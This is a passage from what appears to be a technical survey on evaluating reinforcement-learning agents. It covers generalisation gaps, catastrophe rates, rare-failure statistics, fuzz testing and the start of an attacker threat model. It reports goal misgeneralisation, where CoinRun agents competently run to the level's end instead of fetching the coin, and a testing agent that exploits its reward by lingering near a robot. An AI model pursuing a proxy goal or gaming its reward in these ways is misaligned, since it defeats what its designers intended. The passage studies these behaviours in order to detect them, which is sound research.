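Both benchmarks remain in use. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on 20 levels and tests them on 500 others. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the first 200 levels of each Procgen game for training and only later levels for testing. Researchers also build test sets by varying physical parameters. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a simulated two-legged walker on 1,000 random terrains, each defined by five numbers and a seed.

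Kirk and colleagues point out that when a benchmark offers only seeds, the evaluator can choose how many levels to use but not what differs between them, and so can't tell from a low score whether the agent struggles with wider gaps, faster enemies or unfamiliar backgrounds. They recommend environments that combine procedural generation with factors the evaluator can set. *Before We Adapt* (2026) follows this approach, changing the physical context and the form of the observations in a controlled way to find out which limits the reuse of a trained agent.

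The choice of map generator is another source of uncertainty. According to *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, nobody had systematically studied how this choice affects generalisation. If a robot does well on new maps from one generator, that shows it can handle that generator's maps, but real buildings may differ from all of them.

### The generalisation gap and how it misleads

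The generalisation gap is performance on the training contexts minus performance on the held-out ones:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Consider two invented delivery robots.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training contexts | 96% | 80% |
| Success in held-out contexts | 88% | 78% |
| Generalisation gap | 8 points | 2 points |
| Failures in training contexts | 4% | 20% |
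| Failures in held-out contexts | 12% | 22% |

B has the smaller gap, but it fails almost twice as often as A on new campuses, so A is the better choice there. A's failure rate still triples from 4% outside its training campuses, and an operator who planned for 4% would be badly unprepared. The absolute failure rates on new campuses are the right basis for choosing an agent, and the gap shows why the operator shouldn't rely on the training figures.

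This reversal also occurs in published results. In the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, agents with a small network and 8,000 training levels solved 88.9% of training levels and 84.0% of new ones, a gap of 4.9 points. Agents with a larger network and 2,000 training levels had a larger gap of 6.9 points, but they solved a higher share of both, 97.8% of training levels and 90.9% of new ones.

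Someone might still prefer B because, as Kirk and colleagues argue, benchmark tasks are often very unlike the eventual use, and a small gap suggests that performance will change less in another setting. This argument has some force when the deployment conditions are unknown. But A would be the worse choice only if its success rate fell by over ten points more than B's between the test contexts and the real ones. Evaluating both agents on contexts further from training would test this more directly than comparing their gaps. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as an additional one.

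A gap near zero can also mean that the agent has learned nothing, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly everywhere. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) therefore proposes measuring a "random floor", the return of a random policy on the same training and held-out levels. Keshari trained agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, far fewer than is usual. In Heist, their held-out return was 2.88, no better than the floor of 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the return on training levels to 6.94, well above the floor for those levels, but did not change the held-out return. The gap therefore widened even though the agents got no worse at new levels.

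Keshari also found that test results can depend on whether the policy samples actions from its probabilities or always takes the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with the most likely action, against a random floor of 1.17. In Fruitbot, always taking the most likely action scored better. Betten and colleagues always take the most likely action, which makes a test repeatable, but the policy tested this way may be much worse than the one that will run in practice. Of the 12 Procgen codebases Keshari audited, 11 test on held-out levels. All 11 sampled actions from their probability-based policies, and nine did so without an explicit setting in their test code.

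### Ratios, decibels and curves

Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, propose replacing the difference with a ratio, which they also convert to decibels:

$$G_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})}{R(\pi, C_{\text{train}})}, \qquad G_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} G_{\text{ratio}}.$$

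A ratio makes it easy to set a requirement, such as keeping at least 95% of the training performance. Decibels make large losses stand out: losing half the return is about −3 dB and losing nine tenths is −10 dB. But neither measure solves the problem with agents A and B. B still looks better, with a ratio of 0.975 (−0.11 dB) compared with 0.917 (−0.38 dB) for A. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that no relative measure shows how good the agent was originally, and that failure generalises more easily than success.

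They tried the measures on simulated control tasks. For each task they varied one physical parameter, such as the mass of a pole, in 20 steps from 10% to 200% of its training value. They trained agents with three learning algorithms, five times each, and tested every agent for 30 episodes at each parameter value. They dropped 18 of the 28 tasks because the agents either had not learned them or gave very erratic results.

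Their published averages show two ways these measures can go wrong. The first is the choice of reference. On one pole-balancing task, the differences and ratios for all three algorithms imply the same training return of about 694, so the reference seems to be a value pooled across algorithms, not each agent's own score. The SAC algorithm's ratio of 1.44 on that task therefore shows that it scored 44% above the pooled value, but not that it improved outside its training conditions.

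The other problem is that the logarithm breaks down when returns are close to zero. For the PPO algorithm on a ball-catching task, the average ratio is 0.20, but the average decibel value is +0.07, which would mean no loss. An average of decibel values cannot exceed the decibel value of the average ratio, which is −7.0 here. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska mention numerical problems with near-zero returns on this task, so the decibel average probably excludes the worst results.

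The most useful part of their study may be the curves of return against each parameter. For the delivery robot, such a curve could plot the delivery rate against parcel weight, with the trained range marked. An operator could then read off the weight at which the rate falls below the acceptance threshold, which a single average would not show. Curves can also reveal unexpected results. On the walking tasks, PPO agents did better with stronger hip motors than with the ones they had trained on. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska attribute this to insufficient training, but a ratio above 1 would otherwise look like excellent generalisation.

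An evaluation should therefore report the following together:

- performance on the held-out contexts, as an absolute figure and separately for interpolation and extrapolation
- performance on the training contexts, and the gap
- the result for each context, or at least the worst ones
- a curve along each factor that the evaluator can vary.

Per-context results matter because very different agents can have the same average. One robot with an 88% delivery rate might deliver 88% of parcels on each of 25 new campuses, while another might deliver every parcel on 22 of them and none on the other three. The second robot is still usable on the other 22 if the operator can identify those three campuses in advance. Curves that vary one factor at a time also miss failures that occur only when factors combine, such as a heavy parcel on a wet slope.

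### Whether safety carries over to new environments

An agent can succeed less often in new contexts without causing more accidents, like the robot that halts at a glass door. Kenton, Filos and colleagues therefore counted the two outcomes separately in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their first environment was a 5 × 5 grid with one goal and one lava cell. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. They recorded the share of unseen grids that the agent solved and the share that ended in lava, which they called a catastrophe. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure.

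The baseline agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. After training on 1,000 grids, it still entered the lava on some unseen ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble, which averages the estimates of nine separately trained networks so that one network's mistake seldom decides the action. The other was a "blocker", a classifier that learns from catastrophes during training and blocks actions that look fatal. Both reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the blocker solved fewer unseen grids than the baseline, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

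The success rate was also a poor guide to safety. In a harder version, the agent saw only the cells near it and had to uncover the map as it moved. It solved fewer unseen grids than an agent that saw the whole map, but the two had similar catastrophe rates.

The ensemble result did not carry over to a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels), but combining the five by majority vote or averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. They suspect this is because a CoinRun agent jumps several steps before it lands and cannot change course in mid-air, whereas on the grid the fatal move comes one step before the lava.

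Disagreement within the ensemble could still serve as an alarm. Kenton and colleagues computed a warning score

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' estimates of future return, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. On 1,000 new levels, including $\sigma$ improved the prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents with ten training levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or with more training levels. That limits its practical value, because a warning one step before landing in lava comes too late for anyone to intervene.

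In these small environments, agents that caused no catastrophes in training can still cause them in new contexts from the same distribution. The catastrophe rate therefore needs to be measured separately on held-out contexts. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a real robot.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent in a new context may also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so nothing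 had favoured the intended goal.

In a follow-up test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall. Similarly, if every recipient in training waits at a main entrance, a delivery robot may learn to drive to main entrances rather than to recipients. It will then drive smoothly and safely but take parcels to the wrong place when a recipient waits elsewhere.

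Most of the indicators described so far would not detect this failure or would not show its cause. The collision rate stays low because the agent moves competently. The usual generalisation gap also stays small because ordinary held-out CoinRun levels have the coin at the end, as in training. Held-out return falls when the coin is moved, but it would also fall if the agent moved less competently.

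A success rate can look respectable even when the agent succeeds mostly by accident. In a replication reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent therefore probably collected most of its coins because they lay in its path.

Exposing the problem takes contexts that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, and an indicator for each outcome. Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure:

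- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training distribution and goal misgeneralisation on levels with randomly placed coins. To explain a drop in return, an evaluator should count both kinds of failure on the same test levels. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, which gives a baseline for an agent that ignores the coin.

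They offer a more general definition as well. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average over its trajectories $\tau$. The left side is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue no goal. On constructed trajectories in a small grid, the method put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 0.9999 for an agent heading to the wrong place and at 0.07 for one that had lost its way. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so counting outcomes is the practical choice.

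More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents pursue it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level at test time. However, it is hard to know which factor to vary. The 100,000 training levels varied widely in layout but not in coin position.

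### Leaks and impossible contexts

A held-out set loses its value if its results influence the agent. This happens when a developer trains on test contexts, but also when they use test scores to choose settings or pick the best version of an agent. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and the developer tests each one on 100 contexts. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, with the extra seven points due to luck. A third set of contexts, the validation set, avoids this problem. The developer uses it for all tuning and selection, and the evaluator then uses the test set once, on the final agent.

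The same thing can happen to a whole research field. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, warns that repeated evaluation on the same tasks may produce methods that fit the benchmark without being better in general. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition whose organisers guarded against this by creating four additional games to evaluate entries.

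In a small environment, two different seeds may produce the same level, so the evaluator should compare the levels themselves and remove duplicates.

Some held-out contexts may be impossible, such as a maze with no route to the exit. Cobbe and colleagues believe more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. If 5% of the test contexts are impossible and the training contexts are all solvable, even a perfect agent has a generalisation gap of five percentage points. Impossible contexts affect comparisons between agents less if the agents are tested on the same contexts, because every score is lowered equally.

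Other contexts are solvable but unfair, because the agent lacks the information it needs. If the destination changes between contexts and the robot's inputs do not include it, no single policy can succeed in all of them. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy often needs some indication of the goal when the reward varies. Failures in such contexts reflect the design of the robot's inputs more than its ability to generalise.

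A context may be solvable even if every agent so far has failed in it. The random terrains in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* include many that often remain unsolved, and some of these may be hard rather than impossible. Removing them all would make the test easier and exclude contexts where a better agent could succeed, so evaluators need separate evidence that a context is solvable, such as a solution found by a planner with full knowledge of the terrain.

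## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A delivery robot may do well on its home campus and on every new one, and still run into someone once in 10,000 trips. A few hundred test episodes will probably include no such collision, in which case no indicator computed from them, not even CVaR, can reveal the risk. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two evaluation tasks. Risk estimation means measuring how often the agent fails under a stated distribution of conditions, such as one winter's deliveries. Failure search means finding a failure by any means, usually so that developers can fix it. The two tasks need different tests, and their results are easily confused.

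### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator runs $N$ independent episodes and $k$ of them fail. If every episode has the same failure probability $p$, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution. The upper 95% limit on $p$ is the value $p_U$ at which $k$ failures or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{N-j} = 0.05.$$

This is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies from their behaviour alone, uses this interval because the interval's guarantee holds for every sample size and every value of $p$. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare failures. When a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0%.

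For $k = 0$ the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^N = 0.05$, which gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. With zero failures in 1,000 episodes, the upper limit is about 0.3%. A robot with that record could still hit three people a day on a campus with 1,000 daily deliveries. The 0.3% is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail and has an upper end of about 3.7/N, or 0.37%, so a report should state which it uses.

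The same equation helps evaluators plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.5%, an evaluator needs 598 episodes without a collision, or about 950 with exactly one. The evaluator has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because extending the test after each collision until the limit looks acceptable would void the 95% guarantee.

How many episodes does it take to see a rare failure at all? The chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^N$, so reaching a chance of $c$ requires

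$$N = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, $N$ is about 30,000. With 20,000 episodes, or $2/p$, the chance of missing it is about 13.5%. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts this chance above 50%, which contradicts their own formula.) *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) uses the same expression for $N$ to decide how often to repeat an action in a stochastic simulator. The expression applies to one outcome at a time. If a policy has ten unrelated kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 episodes, then 30,000 episodes have a 95% chance of revealing any particular kind but only about a 60% chance of revealing all ten.

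Measuring a failure rate takes much more testing than seeing one failure. With $N$ episodes and a failure rate of $p$, the standard error as a share of the rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np}$. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore takes about 100 failures, or about a million episodes if one in 10,000 fails.

All these figures assume independent episodes. *CORE-RL* satisfies this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Repeated deliveries on the same few campuses are not independent samples of campuses in general. The limit also covers only the conditions the evaluator sampled.

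### Importance sampling

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its cars must crash less than once per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles of test driving without a crash.

Importance sampling can reduce the cost. The evaluator tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and then corrects for having done so. Let $p_X(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ under the stated distribution, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $C_i$ the verdict on episode $i$ (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass). The estimate is

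$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, C_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p_X(X_i)}{q(X_i)}.$$

For example, suppose 1% of deliveries take place on ice, and the robot hits someone on 5% of those and on almost none of the others. Its true collision rate is about 0.05%. An evaluator who runs 1,000 ordinary test deliveries has about a 61% chance of seeing no collisions. If half of the 1,000 test deliveries are on ice instead, the evaluator can expect about 25 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%, which matches the true rate.

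The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives some probability to every condition in which the agent can fail, but a single estimate can be far off. A dry delivery in this test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one collision on a dry path would raise the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.25%. When the evaluator undersamples a dangerous condition, the estimate is too low in most tests and much too high in a few.

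### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Importance sampling only saves effort if the evaluator knows which starting conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network $f(x)$ to estimate the probability that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. Training such a network normally takes many examples of failure, but one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell only once in 110,000 episodes. The agent's whole training had taken about 300,000 episodes.

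The failure-prediction network was therefore trained on records from the agent's own training, when the agent still fell often. Its inputs were the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. This works if weaker agents fail in related ways, so that a posture that makes a half-trained humanoid fall is still among the riskier ones for the finished agent. The predicted probabilities can all be too high or too low by the same factor without changing their ranking or the resulting mix of tests.

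To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from the stated distribution and kept each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, so that

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\; p_X(x).$$

If $f$ is exact, this choice minimises the estimate's variance. The square root appears because the outcome is still random once the starting condition is fixed, so it is useful to run some tests on conditions of moderate risk.

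They compared the method with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The search figures are medians over five agents.

| Task | Agent | Random testing | With predictor | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure | Car | 1,000 | 5 | 200-fold |
| Episodes to find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
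| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Car | 11,000 | 750 | 15-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The saving is much larger for search than for estimation because a search can stop once it finds one failure, while a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues also used both methods to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was less than a third as likely to fail as the one chosen by random testing. Later versions were not consistently safer, even though return usually rises during training, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

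Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates by running 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, which would be impossible with a physical robot. Without such a check, an evaluator may not notice that the estimate is too low because the predictor has missed a whole class of failures. They suggest running random testing in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the missed failures are too rare for random testing to find.

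### Why search results do not give a failure rate

In the ice example, 25 of 1,000 test deliveries ended in a collision, a raw rate of 2.5%, which is fifty times the true rate. The weights correct this because the evaluator knows how often each condition appeared in the test and how often it appears in use. Most search methods do not allow this correction. They choose each test based on earlier results, so there is no fixed $q$ to divide by, and many of the failures they find are variations of one another.

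In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five guided test methods and random testing on the same agent, a simulated two-legged walker. The share of tests that ended in a counted crash ranged from 1.04% to 5.56% across the six methods. It was 1.81% for random testing, and three of the guided methods had a lower share. An evaluator therefore can't treat the crash share from a guided search as a cautious overestimate of how often the agent fails.

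A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), one agent failed 56 of 100,000 random tests. A method that creates tests with a generative model found a failure of this agent in only one of 20 attempts, and each of the other 19 ran 100,000 tests without finding one. Applying the rule of three to any of those 19 would give an upper limit of 0.003%, almost 20 times lower than the rate random testing had measured.

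Even a failure rate from random testing depends on the range of starting conditions. Lin and colleagues changed that range for three of their four environments, so their failure rates apply to the ranges they chose.

### Indicators for comparing search methods

Researchers compare search methods by how quickly they find failures, how many they find and how much those failures differ.

| Indicator | Calculation |
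|---|---|
| Tests to first failure (F-measure) | Average number of tests up to and including the first failure |
| Unique crashes | Number of distinct failures found within a fixed budget |
| Input diversity | Number of clusters among the starting conditions that led to failure |
| Output diversity | Number of clusters among the trajectories of failed episodes |
| Area under the discovery curve | Area under a plot of unique crashes found so far against time |

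For random testing, the F-measure (unrelated to the classifier score of the same name) is $1/p$. The agent that failed 56 of 100,000 random tests should therefore have needed about 1,790 tests on average to find a failure. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 2,177 over 20 repetitions, which is within the expected error of roughly 22%.

Kang and colleagues define "unique crash" loosely, counting two crashes as different if either the starting point or the trajectory differs. If a car hits the same obstacle in two runs from slightly different positions, that counts as two unique crashes. They argue that the car may have misjudged the obstacle in one run and reacted too slowly in the other. That is possible, but the definition also counts one flaw thousands of times. On the walker, random testing found 8,026 unique crashes, and their trajectories formed about 16 clusters.

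The cluster counts have their own weakness. Kang and colleagues first compress the data to a few dimensions, then choose the number of clusters using a measure of how well separated they are. That measure needs at least two clusters, so the value of 2.0 that appears in much of their results is probably the lowest possible count. Lin and colleagues instead measure diversity as the entropy of all the tests a method generates. A high value means the tests are well spread out, whether or not any of them fails.

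The area under the discovery curve is larger when a method finds crashes earlier. Suppose two methods each find 100 crashes in 12 hours. One finds them at a steady pace over the full 12 hours, which gives an area of 600 crash-hours. The other finds them all at a steady pace in the first hour, which gives 1,150. The area has to be calculated to the end of the time budget, even if a method stops early. Kang and colleagues report that the method CureFuzz ran out of tests within four hours on the MountainCar task, after finding 1,045 crashes. Its area over the full 12 hours should therefore be at least 8 × 1,045 = 8,360, but they report 943. They seem to have calculated the area only up to the time each method stopped, which gives methods that finish early a low area, as if they had found crashes slowly.

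### Checking that a test case is valid

A search for failures will also find situations in which no agent could succeed, and counting these as failures would credit the search method for producing them. Lin and colleagues call a test case valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. They checked that the hardest cases in their chosen ranges could be solved, and published three more agents that others can use to check the failures.

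Kang and colleagues could not do this for their driving simulator, where 66 numbers define each test. Instead, they counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test, which showed that the test was possible. If both policies fail, the method discards the test, even though it may have been possible. The crash count therefore leaves out weaknesses that the two policies share, which may be the most interesting ones for a developer. The second policy failed 2.5% of random tests.

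Other researchers build valid tests from the start. Tappler and colleagues had a search program play *Super Mario Bros.* Whenever Mario died, the program backed up and tried another action. The points it had to return to are "boundary states", where Mario can still escape but a wrong move can lead to certain death. They then placed trained agents at and around these points. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting postures from another agent's successful runs, so an agent had already stayed upright from every posture.

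Intuition is a poor substitute for such checks. In the Mountain Car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kang and colleagues cite starting at the bottom of the valley with no speed as an example of an invalid test, but Lin and colleagues treat almost the same start as the hardest valid one in their version of the task.

### When reward helps the search

Many search methods look for tests where the agent's return is low and vary those, assuming that failures lie nearby. Lin and colleagues argue that this works badly for well-trained agents, whose returns are high almost everywhere. Their alternative, Prior Random Testing (PRT), doesn't use reward. Before testing, a person names the starting conditions that make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. PRT then places each new test in the least-tested part of the range of starting conditions, giving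 priority to the region the person named.

By default, PRT prioritises the edges of the range. Suppose earlier tests used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test at 0.5 would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbours, and a test at 1 would be 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, so PRT chooses a value near 1. If the hardest cases lie in the middle, the tester can remap the scale so that PRT prioritises the middle instead.

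Lin and colleagues tested one agent in each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving out of a valley and walking as a humanoid. In 100,000 random tests, the agents failed between 56 and 226 times. The table shows the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD all use reward.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
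|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| PRT | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| QD | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |

On Cart Pole, every passing test earns a reward of 500, because the agent gets one point per step and the test ends after 500 steps. Reward therefore does not show which passing tests came close to failure. The three reward-guided methods needed three to five times as many tests as random testing, and PRT needed about an eighth as many.

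The opposite holds in Mountain Car, where a car that takes longer to escape the valley earns less, so low returns surround the region where the agent fails. MDPFuzz needed 96.0 tests and PRT needed 444.3, about 4.6 times as many. PRT also started from a slightly wrong guess, since Lin and colleagues had named the middle of the valley as the hardest starting position, but the failures lay further to the right.

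However, MDPFuzz's lead is smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random tests that the agent had passed, and the figure of 96.0 cannot include them. Including them brings MDPFuzz's total to about 2,096 tests, nearly as many as random testing used. At this agent's failure rate, collecting 2,000 passing tests at random would already have had about a 67% chance of turning up a failure. On Cart Pole, the chance is about 99%. An evaluator with a limited number of tests should count the preparation as well.

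PRT's results depend on human insight into the task, which may be harder to get for city driving than for balancing a pole on a cart. On the humanoid task, where 47 numbers define a test, its advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues trained agents with eight different algorithms on the other three tasks. Many failures formed solid blocks in the regions the researchers had expected, but others were isolated points elsewhere. Testing only the hardest cases would miss the isolated failures, so PRT then spreads its tests over the whole range.

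A search method trained with a reward can exploit flaws in that reward, just as an agent can. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke collisions with a factory robot, which used a conventional controller. When the reward depended only on the most dangerous moment of each episode, the pedestrian caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. When the reward added up the danger at every step, the pedestrian caused more collisions in 19. Under the second reward, it could gain by lingering near the moving robot without colliding. Huck and colleagues found that exploits of this kind can severely hamper a search. Even with the first reward, the pedestrian found about as many types of collision as random walking did, though it found more examples of each.

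### Six methods with the same time budget

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five methods of fuzzing, a technique that generates many test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. Each method had 12 hours per environment and ran five times. The environments were MountainCar, BipedalWalker (the two-legged walker on rough ground) and CARLA, a driving simulator. In 1,000 random tests, the agents had failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively. In BipedalWalker, the ranking of the methods depended strongly on the indicator used to compare them.

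| Method | Tests run | Unique crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | Input diversity | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

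Random testing found more crashes than four of the five guided methods, and it also came second on MountainCar. It did well because it is fast, with no time spent choosing the next test. QDFuzz, which looks for failures with different behaviour, was three times as likely as random testing to find a crash with each test, but it ran fewer than a third as many tests. Comparing methods over a fixed 12 hours therefore suits a fast simulator. With a physical robot, where each test takes minutes and somebody has to supervise it, the number of crashes found per test matters more. QDFuzz would then be the better choice if its higher rate held up over a small number of tests.

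CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs, matching the number of starting points Kang and colleagues had supplied for this environment. The method drops starting points early, so it probably stopped using each one after its first crash. If so, the count reflects this rule more than how hard it was to find further crashes.

Testing methods that find more crashes often don't find more diverse ones. SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short any test that resembles earlier ones, found 97 crashes from about eight groups of starting conditions. MDPFuzz found over 100 times as many crashes, but from two groups. (Kang and colleagues at one point describe SeqDivFuzz's figure of 8.0 as output diversity, but their results table lists it under inputs.) The number of groups for SeqDivFuzz varied widely between runs. Its crash trajectories fell into two groups, the minimum, so different starting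 conditions don't guarantee different kinds of failure.

In CARLA, guidance seems to have helped more. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, QDFuzz 195 and random testing 157. But the standard deviation across runs was 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, so five runs are weak evidence for this order. MDPFuzz's crashes again had the lowest output diversity, 2.0 compared with 6.2 for random testing. In every environment, the starting points that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

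### Testing again after a repair

Developers often retrain an agent on the failures that a search has found and then repeat the search. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on crashes from QDFuzz, and a second 12-hour run of QDFuzz then found 1,414 crashes, 41.5% fewer than the 2,418 in the first run.

Other tests did not confirm this apparent improvement in safety. MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes in the retrained agent than in the original. On the same 1,000 random tests, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, and about 15 of the retrained agent's failures were in tests that the original had passed. Three more failures in 1,000 tests are too few to show that the agent had become worse, but they don't suggest that it had improved either. If each agent were tested on a separate random sample, it would take about 30,000 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference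 of that size.

Repeating a search with the same method after retraining mostly shows whether the developers have fixed the failures that method tends to find. To judge the repair, an evaluator should also run a search method that played no part in the retraining and estimate the failure rate from a large random sample.

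## Measuring security against a deliberate attacker

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary deliveries can occur on every delivery if an attacker knows how to create the conditions that cause it. Its frequency in ordinary use is then a poor measure of the risk. An evaluator has to assess instead whether an attacker could find those conditions, what access they would need to create them, and how much damage the failure would cause.

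### The threat model

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities. To plan a test, it helps to divide the capabilities further:

| Part | What the evaluator specifies | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower the return, cause a particular outcome or copy the policy | Make the robot drive down the steps |
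| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the policy and the training | Can run a copy of the policy but cannot read its weights |
| Point of access | Observations, actions, environment dynamics or another agent | The camera image |
| Budget | How large each change may be, and how much computing the attacker may use | No pixel changes by more than 3% of its range |
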